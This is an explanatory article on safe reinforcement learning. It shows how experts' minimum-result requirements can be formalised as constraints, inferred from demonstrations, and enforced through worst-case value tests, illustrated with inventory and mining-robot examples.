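# Safe reinforcement learning with expert-specified constraints: how minimum-result requirements restrict exploration

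## Learning by trial, and why an expert would set a minimum result

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves at a task by acting, recording the results and adjusting its behaviour. Safe reinforcement learning also aims to limit how bad the outcomes can be. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) defined it as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where "reasonable system performance" or respect for safety constraints matters during learning, after it, or both.

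Judging what counts as reasonable usually takes an expert in the field of application, such as a heating engineer, a clinician or a teacher. Experts can often name a level that some result must not fall below, such as a room temperature or the share of customers served, long before anyone knows the best way to run the system. Such a level is a minimum-result requirement, or "minimum" for short.

### A small decision problem

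An exercise from MIT's course *1.041/1.200 Spring 2024* describes a warehouse manager who orders stock each month without knowing how many customers will come. QuantEcon's online lecture *Inventory Management via Q-Learning* gives numbers for a similar problem. This section uses those numbers and treats each period as one month.

The state is what the manager knows before deciding, which here is the number of items in the warehouse, from 0 to 20. The action is the number of items to order, which can be anything from 0 to 20 − x when x items are in stock, because the warehouse holds at most 20. In the transition to the next state, customers buy from the existing stock before the order arrives, so with demand d and order a the new stock is max(x − d, 0) + a. Monthly demand is random, with a 70% chance of no demand, a 21% chance of demand for one item, and smaller chances of demand for more.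 The reward is the month's profit. Each item sells for 1 and costs 0.2 to buy, and each order costs another 0.8 regardless of its size. For example, with 3 items in stock, an order of 5 and a demand of 2, the manager takes in 2, pays 1.8 and starts the next month with 6 items.

A problem of this kind is a Markov decision process if the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the manager reached that state.

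A policy is a rule that gives the action for each state, or the probability of each action. "Order ten when the shelf is empty, otherwise nothing" is a policy. The return is the total reward over one run, usually with later rewards counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is 0.98 in the lecture, so a profit one year away counts for about 78% of its face value. The value of a policy π from state s is its average return over all possible runs, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write as the expectation V^π(s) = E[G | s₀ = s]. Some authors, including García and Fernández, also call this average the "return". That blurs the difference between the average and the result of a single run, which matters a good deal once someone sets a minimum, because a policy with a good average can still produce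 terrible runs.

A manager who knew the costs and the demand probabilities could calculate the best policy without trial and error. QuantEcon does this by recalculating the value of every state until the values converge, which takes 623 rounds. The best policy lets stock run low and then places one large order. Its value is between about 13 and 18, depending on the starting stock.

### Why a learner has to try bad orders

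Now take away the manager's knowledge. The manager sees only the stock, the order placed, the profit and the next month's stock. Q-learning, a standard method for this situation, keeps a table with one estimate q(x, a) for each pair of stock level and order, meaning the value of placing order a at stock x and acting as well as possible from then on. There are 231 possible pairs. Each month changes one entry:

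q(x, a) ← (1 − α) q(x, a) + α [r + γ max q(x′, a′)]

Here r is the month's profit, x′ is the new stock, and the maximum is taken over the orders a′ possible at x′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the new observation moves the old estimate.

The estimates converge to the true values if the manager keeps trying every pair indefinitely. These pairs include ordering 20 items when the warehouse is empty, even though it sells less than half an item a month on average. That order costs 4.8 and takes nearly four years to sell. Choosing actions partly to find out what they lead to is called exploration. An agent that starts with no knowledge needs to explore, because any entry it never updates remains a guess.

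The simplest exploration rule is epsilon-greedy. With probability ε the agent picks a possible action at random; otherwise it picks the action with the highest current estimate. Another approach is to give uncertain actions high estimates. QuantEcon starts every entry of the table at 20, above any true value, so an untried order ranks above a familiar one until a trial lowers its estimate.

The lecture combines both rules. The policy read from the table is poor after 10,000 steps, better but still visibly wrong after a million, and close to the best policy after five million. The random share ε starts at 1 and shrinks by a millionth of itself at each step, so at least 99% of decisions in the first 10,000 steps are random. At one month per step, that is more than eight centuries of nearly random ordering. A computer can get through it in moments with simulated customers, but a real shop would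 go bankrupt.

Exploration can do worse harm than bankruptcy. García and Fernández observe that most exploration methods ignore risk, and that an agent learning to fly a helicopter with epsilon-greedy exploration can crash it repeatedly. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues make the same criticism of R-max, a method that treats unexplored actions optimistically. They add that strategies which explore coherently over long stretches could do more harm than random ones, since consistently following a bad plan can take an agent further into danger than isolated bad actions.

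### Regret, and the two ends of a confidence range

Learning is usually measured by regret, which is the reward the learner loses over T steps compared with following the best policy from the start. If a constraint rules out some policies, the comparison is with the best remaining one. Boxiao Chen, Jiashuo Jiang and colleagues (2022) study a harder stock problem, with unknown demand and unreliable supply, and give an algorithm whose regret grows like L + √T, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors. L is the delay between order and delivery, and the result holds when L is at least of the order of log T. When regret grows like √T, the average loss per step falls over time. If regret were exactly √T, it would total 10 after 100 months and 100 after 10,000, so the average loss per month would fall from 0.1 to 0.01.

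Regret is a sum, so it is 50 whether the manager loses 1 in each of fifty months or loses 50 in a single month and has to close. An expert who sets a minimum cares very much which of these happened, but low regret doesn't show whether the losses were spread out or came all at once.

Checking whether a rule meets a minimum requires accounting for the uncertainty in its results. A confidence range is the range of values that the observations so far leave plausible, and it narrows as trials accumulate. Suppose that the manager has followed rule A for 100 months, with an average profit of 0.20 and a range from 0.15 to 0.25, and rule B for only five months, with an average of 0.15 and a range from −0.2 to 0.5. An optimistic learner compares the upper ends and tries B. An expert who wants an average profit of at least 0.1 should instead look at the lower ends, which are the pessimistic estimates.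 Rule A passes this test, but rule B does not yet, although its average so far is also above 0.1.

So optimism leads the agent towards the actions that a cautious expert has least reason to accept. Much of the research on safe exploration is about managing this conflict.

The pessimistic end accounts only for uncertainty about the probabilities in the process. García and Fernández distinguish this from the uncertainty due to chance in the process itself. To guard against not knowing the probabilities, one can choose the policy with the highest expected return under the least favourable model that is still plausible. More data shrink the set of plausible models, but even a policy that the manager understands perfectly can have an awful month by chance.

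### Why a low reward for bad results is not a minimum

Penalising bad results does not always prevent them. If each customer who leaves empty-handed reduces the reward, the agent will sometimes learn to keep enough stock. But an agent that maximises total reward will accept the penalty whenever it gains more elsewhere.

Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, compared a constraint with a penalty in simulated heating and ventilation. Their planning controller had to minimise energy use and carbon emissions while keeping every room within its comfort band. One version was required to keep predicted temperatures inside the band, and the other incurred a penalty of weight w for each degree outside it. With w at 100,000, the two versions gave identical results on 30 training scenarios. With w at 3,000, the penalised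 version reduced energy use and carbon emissions by 3% relative to the constrained version, but its comfort loss was six times as large. With w at 1,000, its comfort loss was more than 800 times as large.

A large enough penalty can therefore replace a constraint. The threshold is the shadow price, which is the loss in the main objective from meeting the requirement a little more fully. It isn't known beforehand, and it changes. On 48 buildings new to the controller, the weight of 3,000 gave about 76 times the comfort loss of the constrained form, and the weight that had scored best on the training scenarios did 3.9% worse overall.

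*CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained policy learning, notes that large penalty coefficients make the learning signal noisier and can leave the agent far too cautious. In some problems, no coefficient works, whatever its size. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, gives an example with two states, left and right. An agent on the left can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns +1 on the main reward and −1 on a second reward that the expert cares about. An agent that starts on the right earns +1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the second reward must average at least zero.

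Suppose that three runs in four start on the left. If the agent moves with probability m, the second reward averages 0.25 − 0.75m, so the best permitted policy moves one time in three. If the two rewards are merged, with weight λ on the second, moving yields a reward of 1 − λ and staying yields 0. When λ is below 1, the agent always moves and breaks the minimum. When λ is above 1, it never moves and gives up available reward. When λ is 1, every policy scores the same, including those that break the minimum.

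Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, also object to penalties because they weaken accountability. An outsider can check a stated level, and lowering it is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the requirement just as surely but passes for routine tuning. They accept penalties for soft preferences, which seems right, because a penalty expresses the preference better than a limit does if a bit more discomfort really is acceptable for enough money. An expert's minimum is for cases where no amount of money would make a worse result acceptable.

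An agent learns from a penalty only by incurring it, whatever the penalty's weight. García and Fernández write that an agent exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable. One method they review needs repeated errors, such as helicopter crashes or company bankruptcies, to estimate the probability of ending in an error state. They conclude that in high-risk settings an agent cannot avoid every undesirable situation without some knowledge from outside its own experience. An expert can supply that knowledge before the agent makes such errors.

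### Acceptable at the end, or acceptable all the way through

"The agent must meet the minimum" can mean that its final policy must be acceptable, or that its behaviour must be acceptable on every day of training. García and Fernández's definition allows either reading. Kushwaha and colleagues ask for constraints to be satisfied during both training and deployment.

Chen and colleagues have results that separate the two. They trained three learning agents on the heating task. The first had a fixed penalty for discomfort. The second had an adjusted penalty, whose weight rose while discomfort in training exceeded a threshold. The third had a projection, in which a model of the building replaced each proposed action with the nearest one it predicted would keep the room in its band. The figures below are losses per step in thousandths, so lower is better, and total loss combines comfort, energy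 and carbon.

| Agent (Chen and colleagues) | Comfort loss, 50,000 steps | Comfort loss, 3 million steps | Total loss, 50,000 steps | Total loss, 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 21.9 | 21.2 | 92.3 | 47.1 |
| Adjusted penalty | 21.3 | 1.6 | 93.2 | 28.0 |
| Projection | 0.14 | 0.13 | 61.4 | 57.2 |

Early on, both penalty agents lost about 150 times as much comfort as the projected one. By the end, the adjusted penalty had the lowest total loss by a wide margin. The projected agent had improved for a while but then began wasting energy, and the experimenters could not determine why. The adjusted penalty would probably suit someone who trains in a simulator and installs only the finished policy, but not someone whose agent learns in an occupied building, where the occupants live through the first 50,000 steps. The fixed penalty did badly both early and at the end, even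 though its weight was about four times the shadow price. Chen and colleagues suspect that sharing a single reward among all the rooms diluted the signal.

These are small experiments, with two runs per agent at the longest training length and four test scenarios of a week each. The tests also left out the random variation the agents use to explore, so they may understate how uncomfortable training was.

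Simulation is the standard way to keep the two demands separate, and Amodei and colleagues recommend exploring there as much as possible. But they expect that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly.

### A short history

Researchers studied the mathematics of constrained decisions before they worried about exploration. In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Altman (1999) considered a single controller that has several objectives, such as delay, loss and throughput, and optimises one while keeping the others within limits. When the probabilities are known and the problem is small, linear programming finds the best permitted policy without trial and error.

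Learning agents lack those probabilities, and by 2015 researchers had proposed many partial remedies. García and Fernández sorted them into methods that change what the agent maximises and methods that change how it explores. They placed constraints on expected return in the first group and warned that these constraints do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

A year later, Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration among five practical research problems concerning accidents in AI systems, and called it arguably the most studied of the five. They wrote that engineers could often get by with hard-coded rules, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. That works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test environments,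 also included safe exploration among its problems. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, Altman's framework has since become the prevalent way to state safety requirements in reinforcement learning.

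## Turning an expert's minimum into a constraint

The requirement "the result must be at least 10" is too ambiguous for a program to check as stated. The expert may mean that it must hold at every step, in every run, on average or nearly always, and these readings can permit very different behaviour.

*Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues, 2017) studies POMDPs, which are decision problems in which the agent cannot see the whole state. In one example, action A gives a reward of 100 or 0 with equal chance, action B always gives 20, and any reward below 10 is undesirable. A's average reward is 50, well above the minimum, but half the time A gives nothing.

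### Five readings of "at least"

In the table, m is the minimum, r_t is the result at step t, G is the total over a run, and P and E are the probability and average under the agent's policy. The result can be the reward or something else the expert cares about, such as the number of customers served.

| Reading | Formula | One choice between A and B, with m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | P(r_t ≥ m for every t) = 1 | Only B |
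| In every run | Worst-case value of G ≥ m | Only B |
| On average over runs | E[G] ≥ m | A or B |
| With at least a stated probability | P(G ≥ m) ≥ 1 − α | For α = 0.1, A at most one time in five |
| In total, compared with a baseline policy | G₁ + … + G_K ≥ (1 − κ) · K · V_b after every run K | For κ = 0.5 and B as the baseline, A only after B has built up a reserve |

In the last row, V_b is the average return of the baseline policy, a policy already in use, and κ is the share of that return the expert is willing to lose.

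To check the other rows, suppose the agent picks A with probability p. Its average payment is 50p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 30p, and the payment falls below 10 with probability p/2. Every value of p satisfies the average reading, so the agent always picks A and earns 50 on average. Under the every-run reading, p/2 must be zero, so the agent always picks B and earns 20. If the payment must reach 10 with probability at least 0.9, then p/2 can be at most 0.1, so the agent picks A one time in five and earns 26 on average.

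Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018) study the probabilistic form in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*. Setting the risk α to zero turns it into the every-run form. They note that the best policy may have to randomise, as it does here. An agent that must always make the same choice can only pick B, and gives up 6 on average. The constraint doesn't limit how bad the failing runs are, so it would still permit A one time in five if A's bad outcome were a loss of 1,000.

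Sometimes, as in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), "high probability" refers to the trained model meeting its limit, not to each run doing so.

A policy can meet a minimum average result and still fall short of it in most runs. Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues compare a policy that yields a reward of 10,000 in one run out of a hundred with a policy that yields 100 in ninety-nine runs out of a hundred. Both yield nothing otherwise. The averages are 100 and 99, so both policies satisfy a minimum average of 90, although the first almost always yields nothing. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other physical systems, warns that limits on expected cost cannot certify individual actions.

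The every-step and every-run readings agree when a run has only one choice, but they differ when it has two. If the expert requires at least 10 from each choice, the agent must pick B both times, for a total of 40. If the expert instead requires at least 20 from the run as a whole, the agent can start with A. If A pays 100, the run has already met its minimum and the agent can pick A again. If A pays 0, the agent must pick B, which brings the total to exactly 20. This policy never falls below the minimum, and its total averages 85.

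The baseline reading also lets good results offset later risks, but across runs. With B as the baseline and an accepted loss of half, the agent needs a total of at least 10K after K runs. It can't start with A, because a return of 0 would put it below the minimum. After one run of B it has 20, which is just enough to still meet the minimum after a failed trial of A. If that trial yields 100 instead, the agent can then fail ten times in a row without falling below the minimum. A version of the formula with expected instead of actual returns would permit A from the start, since A's expected return of 50 is more than B's 20.

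### From a floor to a ceiling

Most algorithms for constrained decision problems take an upper limit on a cost, whereas an expert's minimum m is a lower limit on a result r. In principle, changing the sign converts one into the other, because r ≥ m is the same as −r ≤ −m. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) do this in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* for safety functions from control theory that have to stay positive. But the rest of their analysis assumes costs between 0 and 1, and several of their proofs fail if costs can be negative.

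A shift fixes that. If results lie between 0 and M, define the cost as

c = 1 − r/M

and the floor r ≥ m becomes the ceiling c ≤ 1 − m/M. In the example M is 100, so B costs 0.8, A costs 0 or 1, and the ceiling is 0.9. Over a run of T steps, a floor of m on the total result becomes a ceiling of T − m/M on the total cost, if later steps count as much as earlier ones. This works only if all runs have the same length, which Wachi and colleagues assume. If the agent can end a run early, it can lower its total cost just by stopping, without producing anything more.

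Other costs change the meaning of the requirement. The cost can be defined as the shortfall, max(m − r, 0), so that good results cannot make up for bad ones. A then has an average cost of 5, despite its average payment of 50. The cost can also be defined as 1 whenever the result is below m and 0 otherwise. Its average is then the probability of falling short, so limiting it gives the probabilistic reading. Two engineers can both tell an expert they have capped the average cost and be enforcing different requirements, so the expert should ask how they defined the cost as well as where they set the limit.

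### Which constraints convert into which

Wachi and colleagues compare seven common constraint formulations. One kind of constraint converts into another if every constraint of the first kind has a counterpart of the second kind that permits exactly the same policies. In the table, ξ is the ceiling and "certain" means with probability 1.

| Formulation | Relation to the others |
|---|---|
| Average total cost at most ξ | Converts into a limit on the average cost at each step |
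| Average time in unsafe states at most ξ | Converts into a limit on average total cost |
| Probability of ever entering an unsafe state at most ξ | Has only a stricter substitute, the limit on average time |
| Average cost at each step at most ξ_t | Most general of the limits on averages |
| Total cost at most ξ, certain | Converts into a certain limit at each step that can change |
| Cost at each step at most ξ, certain | Special case of a limit that can change |
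| Cost at each step at most ξ_t, certain | Most general of the certain limits |

The step from totals to single steps relies on a running budget. The budget η starts at ξ, and each step uses some of it up:

η_{t+1} = (η_t − c_t)/γ

where γ is the discount factor for costs. The total cost stays within ξ exactly when no step costs more than the budget then remaining. In the two-choice example, without discounting, the ceiling is 2 − 20/100 = 1.8. If A pays nothing, it costs 1 and leaves 0.8, which is exactly the cost of B. If A pays 100, the whole 1.8 remains and the agent can afford either action. The limit at each step therefore depends on the run so far, and the agent has to keep track of the budget as if it were part of the state.

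The conversion is of limited use for averages. The limit at each step is then the average budget remaining, which depends on the policy being judged, so no expert could specify the limits in advance.

Limiting the average number of steps spent in unsafe states, as a substitute for limiting the probability of entering one, can be far too strict. The probability is never higher than the average, so a cap on the average also caps the probability. But suppose a policy enters an unsafe state in one run out of ten and then stays there for five steps. Its probability of entering an unsafe state is 0.1, which meets a limit of 0.1, but it averages 0.5 unsafe steps per run, five times that limit.

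The survey has no theorem for converting limits on averages into limits that hold with certainty, and its seven forms of constraint do not include comparison with a baseline policy. Wachi and colleagues observe that limits that must hold with certainty usually give more safety but less reward. They also find that algorithms for limits that must hold with certainty at each step are typically designed to meet them during training, while algorithms for limits on totals are usually designed to meet them only once training has converged.

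### How experts state their constraints

The simplest constraint is a number, such as a minimum room temperature. The agent then has to find out which actions produce acceptable results.

A list of permitted actions moves that work to the expert. In the warehouse problem, an expert might forbid any order of more than ten items. This removes 55 of the 231 pairs of stock level and order, so the agent never tries them. The rule is also easy to enforce. But the list doesn't set a minimum for profit or customers served, so its value depends on how well the expert predicts what orders lead to. If the best order were twelve items, the agent would never learn that because it could not try it.

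Logical formulas can express conditions that a single number can't. Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate (2023), in *System III*, write expert knowledge in first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". A parking rule becomes

for all objects i: distance(s, object_i) ≥ b

where s is the agent's state and b is the minimum distance. Another of their rules lets a car come closer to an obstacle if it slows down. A trained model predicts the next state, the program checks the formula on that prediction, and the agent receives an extra reward of 1 if the formula holds and 0 if it does not.

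Barez and colleagues report safer exploration in a pole-balancing task and in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. However, the formula only affects the reward, so, as with a penalty, the agent will break the rule if doing so brings enough reward from the task. The check also depends on accurate predictions. In their example of a slippery grid, the model initially predicts that every move succeeds, although 15% of moves take the robot to a random neighbouring square or leave it where it is.

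It is also easy to make mistakes when writing formulas. At one point, *System III* reverses the inequality in its grid example, which would require the robot to stay close to every unsafe square. A program would enforce this rule as written, even though a human reader can see at once what was intended.

Temporal logic adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", so an expert can require that an order always follows within two months of stock falling below three. Wachi and colleagues consider such languages a good way to use human knowledge. Researchers also use them to build shields, which block or replace actions that could break a rule.

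Plain language is the easiest way for most experts to state a constraint. Wachi and colleagues point to work from 2021 that takes this approach to safety constraints, and they expect large language models to make it more practical. But a person or a model still has to decide what a sentence such as "don't let the shop run out" means. It could set a limit for each day or for the yearly average, and an agent that guesses wrong may behave badly while satisfying the rule as it interpreted it.

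### Inferring constraints from what experts do

Some experts can't state their constraints but follow them reliably. Suppose an experienced warehouse manager always reorders when five items are left, although profit alone would favour letting the stock run lower. The manager may be respecting a minimum that nobody wrote down. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is designed to infer such constraints from demonstrations, which are records of an expert at work.

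Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with two bridges. The reward favours reaching a goal quickly, and the lower bridge is shorter. The expert takes the upper bridge because a lion sits on the lower one. The simulator in which the agent trains has no lion. Their method goes roughly as follows:

1. Train the agent to maximise the known reward under the constraints inferred so far. At first there are none, so the agent takes the lower bridge.
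2. Compare the agent's runs with the expert's.
3. Adjust a neural network that estimates, for each state and action, whether the action is allowed. Raise the estimate where the expert went and lower it where the agent went. Where both went, the changes tend to cancel.
4. Retrain the agent under the new constraints, and repeat until it behaves like the expert.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) formulates the third step as choosing the cost function c that maximises J(π, c) − J(π_E, c), where J is the expected total cost, π is the agent's policy and π_E is the expert's. The best c assigns cost to behaviour that the agent shows and the expert avoids.

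The evidence for a constraint comes from rewards that the expert passed up. Anwar and colleagues assume that an expert picks each allowed run with a probability proportional to e^(βG), where G is the run's return and β measures how consistently the expert prefers better runs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an expert who always takes a path worth 9 when a shorter path is worth 10. With β = 1 and both paths allowed, the expert would take the longer path with probability e⁹/(e⁹ + e¹⁰), or about 0.27. The probability of doing so ten times in a row is about two in a million. If the shorter path is forbidden, that probability is 1, so ten such demonstrations are strong evidence of a constraint.

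If we add a third path worth only 2, an expert who is allowed to use it will still take the path worth 9 about 999 times in 1,000. Ten demonstrations that avoid the third path are almost equally likely whether it is allowed or forbidden, so they give hardly any information about which is true. This is the main reason several constraints can fit the same demonstrations.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, counted the possible unsafe areas in a grid of 25 squares, where an expert takes the shortest route that avoids a U-shaped unsafe area. Before any demonstration there are 2²⁵ possibilities, or about 34 million. Four demonstrations show that the squares on the expert's routes are safe, which leaves 256. Any shorter route that the expert did not take must contain at least one unsafe square, which leaves three. In these three, two squares remain in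 doubt, and either or both could be unsafe. No further demonstration of this kind would settle it, because every shorter route that passes through one of them also passes through the other.

A method therefore needs a rule for choosing. Liu and colleagues describe a preference for the smallest set of forbidden states and actions that explains the expert's behaviour, and Anwar and colleagues build this preference into their training. It stops the method from forbidding everything the expert didn't do, but it is a questionable default where safety matters, because it allows whatever the demonstrations leave open. Chou and colleagues can instead mark only the squares that are unsafe under every remaining possibility. In their grid, that would leave both doubtful squares unmarked, and an agent that avoided only marked squares could enter an unsafe one. It seems better for an exploring agent to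 avoid doubtful squares until an expert clears them.

Both a penalty and a constraint can explain the expert's detour in the original demonstrations, but they can lead an agent to act differently in a new setting. Suppose the inferred penalty for the short path is 1.5, which lowers its value from 10 to 8.5, below the longer path's 9. If the longer path is worth only 8 in the new setting, an agent with the penalty takes the short path, while an agent with the constraint still avoids it.

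To test how well constraints carry over between robots, Anwar and colleagues inferred a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot and applied it to a different robot and to a copy of the original with two legs disabled. Both reached expert level. Two simpler methods also avoided all violations, but they forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than robots that ignored the constraints. Anwar and colleagues' method assumes that actions have predictable results, and it looks only for things the expert never does.

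These methods also depend on the expert being good at the task. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) suggests that, given suboptimal demonstrations, its method would infer constraints that make them look optimal. The warehouse manager who reorders at five items may do so only out of habit. Chou and colleagues allow for some human error. In a driving simulator, they treated a route as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the cost of the human driver's route. A wider margin guards against more error but leaves fewer unsafe routes to learn from.

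### Where inference stands in 2026

In Anwar and colleagues' method, the agent has to break a constraint before it can learn it. For example, it has to cross the lion's bridge before comparison with the expert can rule that bridge out. This is harmless in a simulator. Later methods avoided such exploration by using recorded data, but still needed records of possibly unsafe behaviour.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn constraints from the expert's safe runs alone. They train a model of how the system moves, make small random changes to the expert's actions, and use the model to predict the results. If a changed run is predicted to earn more reward than the expert's, including the estimated value of its final state, they treat it as forbidden. If the expert and the model are both perfect,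 any such run must break the constraint at some point. They combine this method with equations that hold at the best solution of any constrained problem, which relate the rewards an expert forgoes to the constraints that prevent the expert from earning them.

On five simulated robots, their method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with an earlier method that used four times as much additional, possibly unsafe data. For one four-legged robot, violations fell from about 88 to 3 per 1,000 steps, while the reward fell by a tenth. Another robot still had about 18 violations per 1,000 steps. The improvement is large, but it does not guarantee safety. The method also needs to know the expert's reward function, and its invented runs are only as good as the model's predictions away from the demonstrations.

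The problem is much easier if an expert can name the quantity to constrain, even if they can't specify its minimum. In another test, Zhang and colleagues assumed that a robot's position had to stay above an unknown minimum, and estimated that minimum from a single demonstration. The true value was −3. They got −2.98 for one robot and −2.05 for another, whose demonstration was further from optimal. The second estimate would have excluded some acceptable positions. The earlier method estimated −3.99 for the second robot, which is a more dangerous error because it permits positions that the true constraint forbids.

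Inferring constraints can require many demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) aims to reduce that number by choosing which demonstrations to request, and tests this in simulation and on a real robot arm. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) does not assume that all experts want the same thing. It groups demonstrations by the preferences they seem to reflect and looks for constraints that all the groups share. This should help when two managers value profit and service differently but both refuse to let stock fall below five.

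*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) infers constraints from people's preferences between behaviours instead of from demonstrations, and covers robot control, driving and language models. This approach could suit experts who can recognise unacceptable behaviour but couldn't perform the task themselves.

Inferring a constraint from demonstrations doesn't remove the need to ask the expert which reading applies. Anwar and colleagues assume from the start that the constraint is absolute. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* assumes that it holds on average and leaves constraints that hold with a stated probability to future work.

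## Minimums that every run must meet

If every run must meet a minimum, a single possible bad outcome rules out an action, however unlikely that outcome is. Chatterjee and colleagues (2017) worked out exactly which actions such a minimum leaves open. Their task, which they call guaranteed payoff optimisation, is to find the policy with the highest average return among those whose worst-case value is at least a given minimum t. A policy's worst-case value is the lowest return that any of its possible runs can give.

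### A robot that can't see what it is mining

Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate the task with a mining robot. The ore is type 1 with probability 0.9 and type 2 with probability 0.1, and the robot can't see which. It has a mining mode for each type, which always works on that type but fails permanently on the other. It also has a safe mode, which works 60% of the time and changes nothing when it fails. Alternatively, it can take one step to identify the ore with a sensor and then use the right mode.

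The agent receives a reward of 100 for mined ore one step after the successful attempt, and the discount factor is ½. The return is therefore 50 if the first action succeeds, 25 if the second does, 12.5 if the third does, and so on. In this example, requiring a minimum return sets a deadline for mining the ore.

| Policy | Average return | Worst-case value | Best choice for a minimum of |
|---|---|---|---|
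| Bet on type 1 at once | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe mining up to twice, then sense | 37 | 6.25 | More than 3.125, up to 6.25 |
| Safe mining once, then sense | 35 | 12.5 | More than 6.25, up to 12.5 |
| Sense at once | 25 | 25 | More than 12.5, up to 25 |
| None qualifies | | | More than 25 |

Without a minimum, the robot should bet on type 1, which returns 50 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. A minimum of 25 forces it to use the sensor first. A minimum of 12.5 leaves time for one attempt at safe mining, which returns 50 with probability 0.6. If that attempt fails, the robot uses the sensor and gets 12.5, so the average return is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 12.5 = 35.

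The average return falls in jumps as the minimum rises. Lowering the minimum from 13 to 12.5 raises the average return from 25 to 35. Even a minimum of 0.01 rules out the bet on type 1, and every remaining policy averages less than 37.5.

### Which actions the minimum leaves open

The robot has so few policies that one can list them all. For larger problems, Chatterjee and colleagues give a test that checks one action at a time. It uses the worst-case value of a situation, W, which is the best return that any policy can guarantee from that situation on. A situation here means the set of states that the agent might be in, given what it has seen so far. The test also uses R, the amount still to be earned. At the start R equals t, and after a step with reward r it becomes

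R ← (R − r)/γ

The division by γ accounts for delay. With γ = ½, a robot that earns nothing in one step needs twice as much from the next step on.

An action is allowed if, for every situation that could follow it,

r + γ · W(next situation) ≥ R

For the robot, W is 25 while the ore is unknown, 50 after the robot identifies it, 100 after the robot mines it, and 0 after an attempt in the wrong mode. With t = 12, the test gives the following results.

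| | Still to be earned | Guaranteed by safe mining | Guaranteed by sensing | Guaranteed by a bet on either type | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 | 12.5 | 25 | 0 | Safe mining or sensing |
| After one failed attempt at safe mining | 24 | 12.5 | 25 | 0 | Sensing only |

Safe mining guarantees 12.5 because a failed attempt leaves the robot where it was, one step later, and the delay halves the 25 that sensing guarantees. The robot has learned nothing about the ore, and each action guarantees the same amount as before. But the amount the robot must still earn has doubled, and only sensing guarantees that much. The robot then senses, uses the right mode and ends with 12.5, just above the minimum.

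The actions allowed in a state can therefore depend on what the run has earned and how long it has taken. With t = 5, safe mining would still be allowed after one failure, when R is 10, but not after two, when R is 20. A policy that depends only on the state, or on the probabilities of the possible states, can't make this distinction. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if any policy meets the minimum, there is a best policy that depends only on those probabilities and R.

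They also prove that a policy meets the minimum exactly when it uses only allowed actions. Suppose it does. The inequality above rearranges to W(next situation) ≥ (R − r)/γ, and the right-hand side is the new R, so the agent always arrives in a situation whose worst-case value covers what it still has to earn. After n steps, its discounted rewards add up to t − γⁿR. R never exceeds W, which has a fixed upper bound, and γⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the complete run returns at least t.

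If the policy ever takes a forbidden action, even with a tiny probability, W will be below the new R in at least one situation that could follow. No policy can guarantee more than W from there, so whatever the agent does next, some possible run ends below t.

An agent can choose among the allowed actions by any method, even at random, without risking a result below the minimum. Epsilon-greedy exploration is safe if it picks random actions only from the allowed set, but including any other action makes it unsafe, no matter how small ε is.

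### Computing the worst-case values

The worst-case values come from a calculation in which an imaginary adversary, instead of chance, decides what happens. Every value starts at zero. Each round then recalculates the value of every situation B from the values of the situations B′ that could follow:

W(B) = max over actions a of [ min over possible B′ of ( r + γ W(B′) ) ]

In the robot's problem, the first round assigns a value of 100 to mined ore, the second assigns 50 to identified ore, the third assigns 25 to unknown ore, and the fourth changes nothing.

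The formula contains no probabilities, so the calculation needs only the set of states that the agent might be in. The number of such sets can still grow exponentially with the number of states, but the calculation can stop early. If no reward is negative, which one can always arrange by shifting the rewards and the minimum, the unfinished values never exceed the exact ones. An agent that relies on them may rule out some good actions, but it can't violate the minimum. If the unfinished value at the start is at least t, the agent will always have an allowed action. The method works best when the agent can see each reward as it earns it. Otherwise, the exact values are much harder to compute, and one has to use low estimates.

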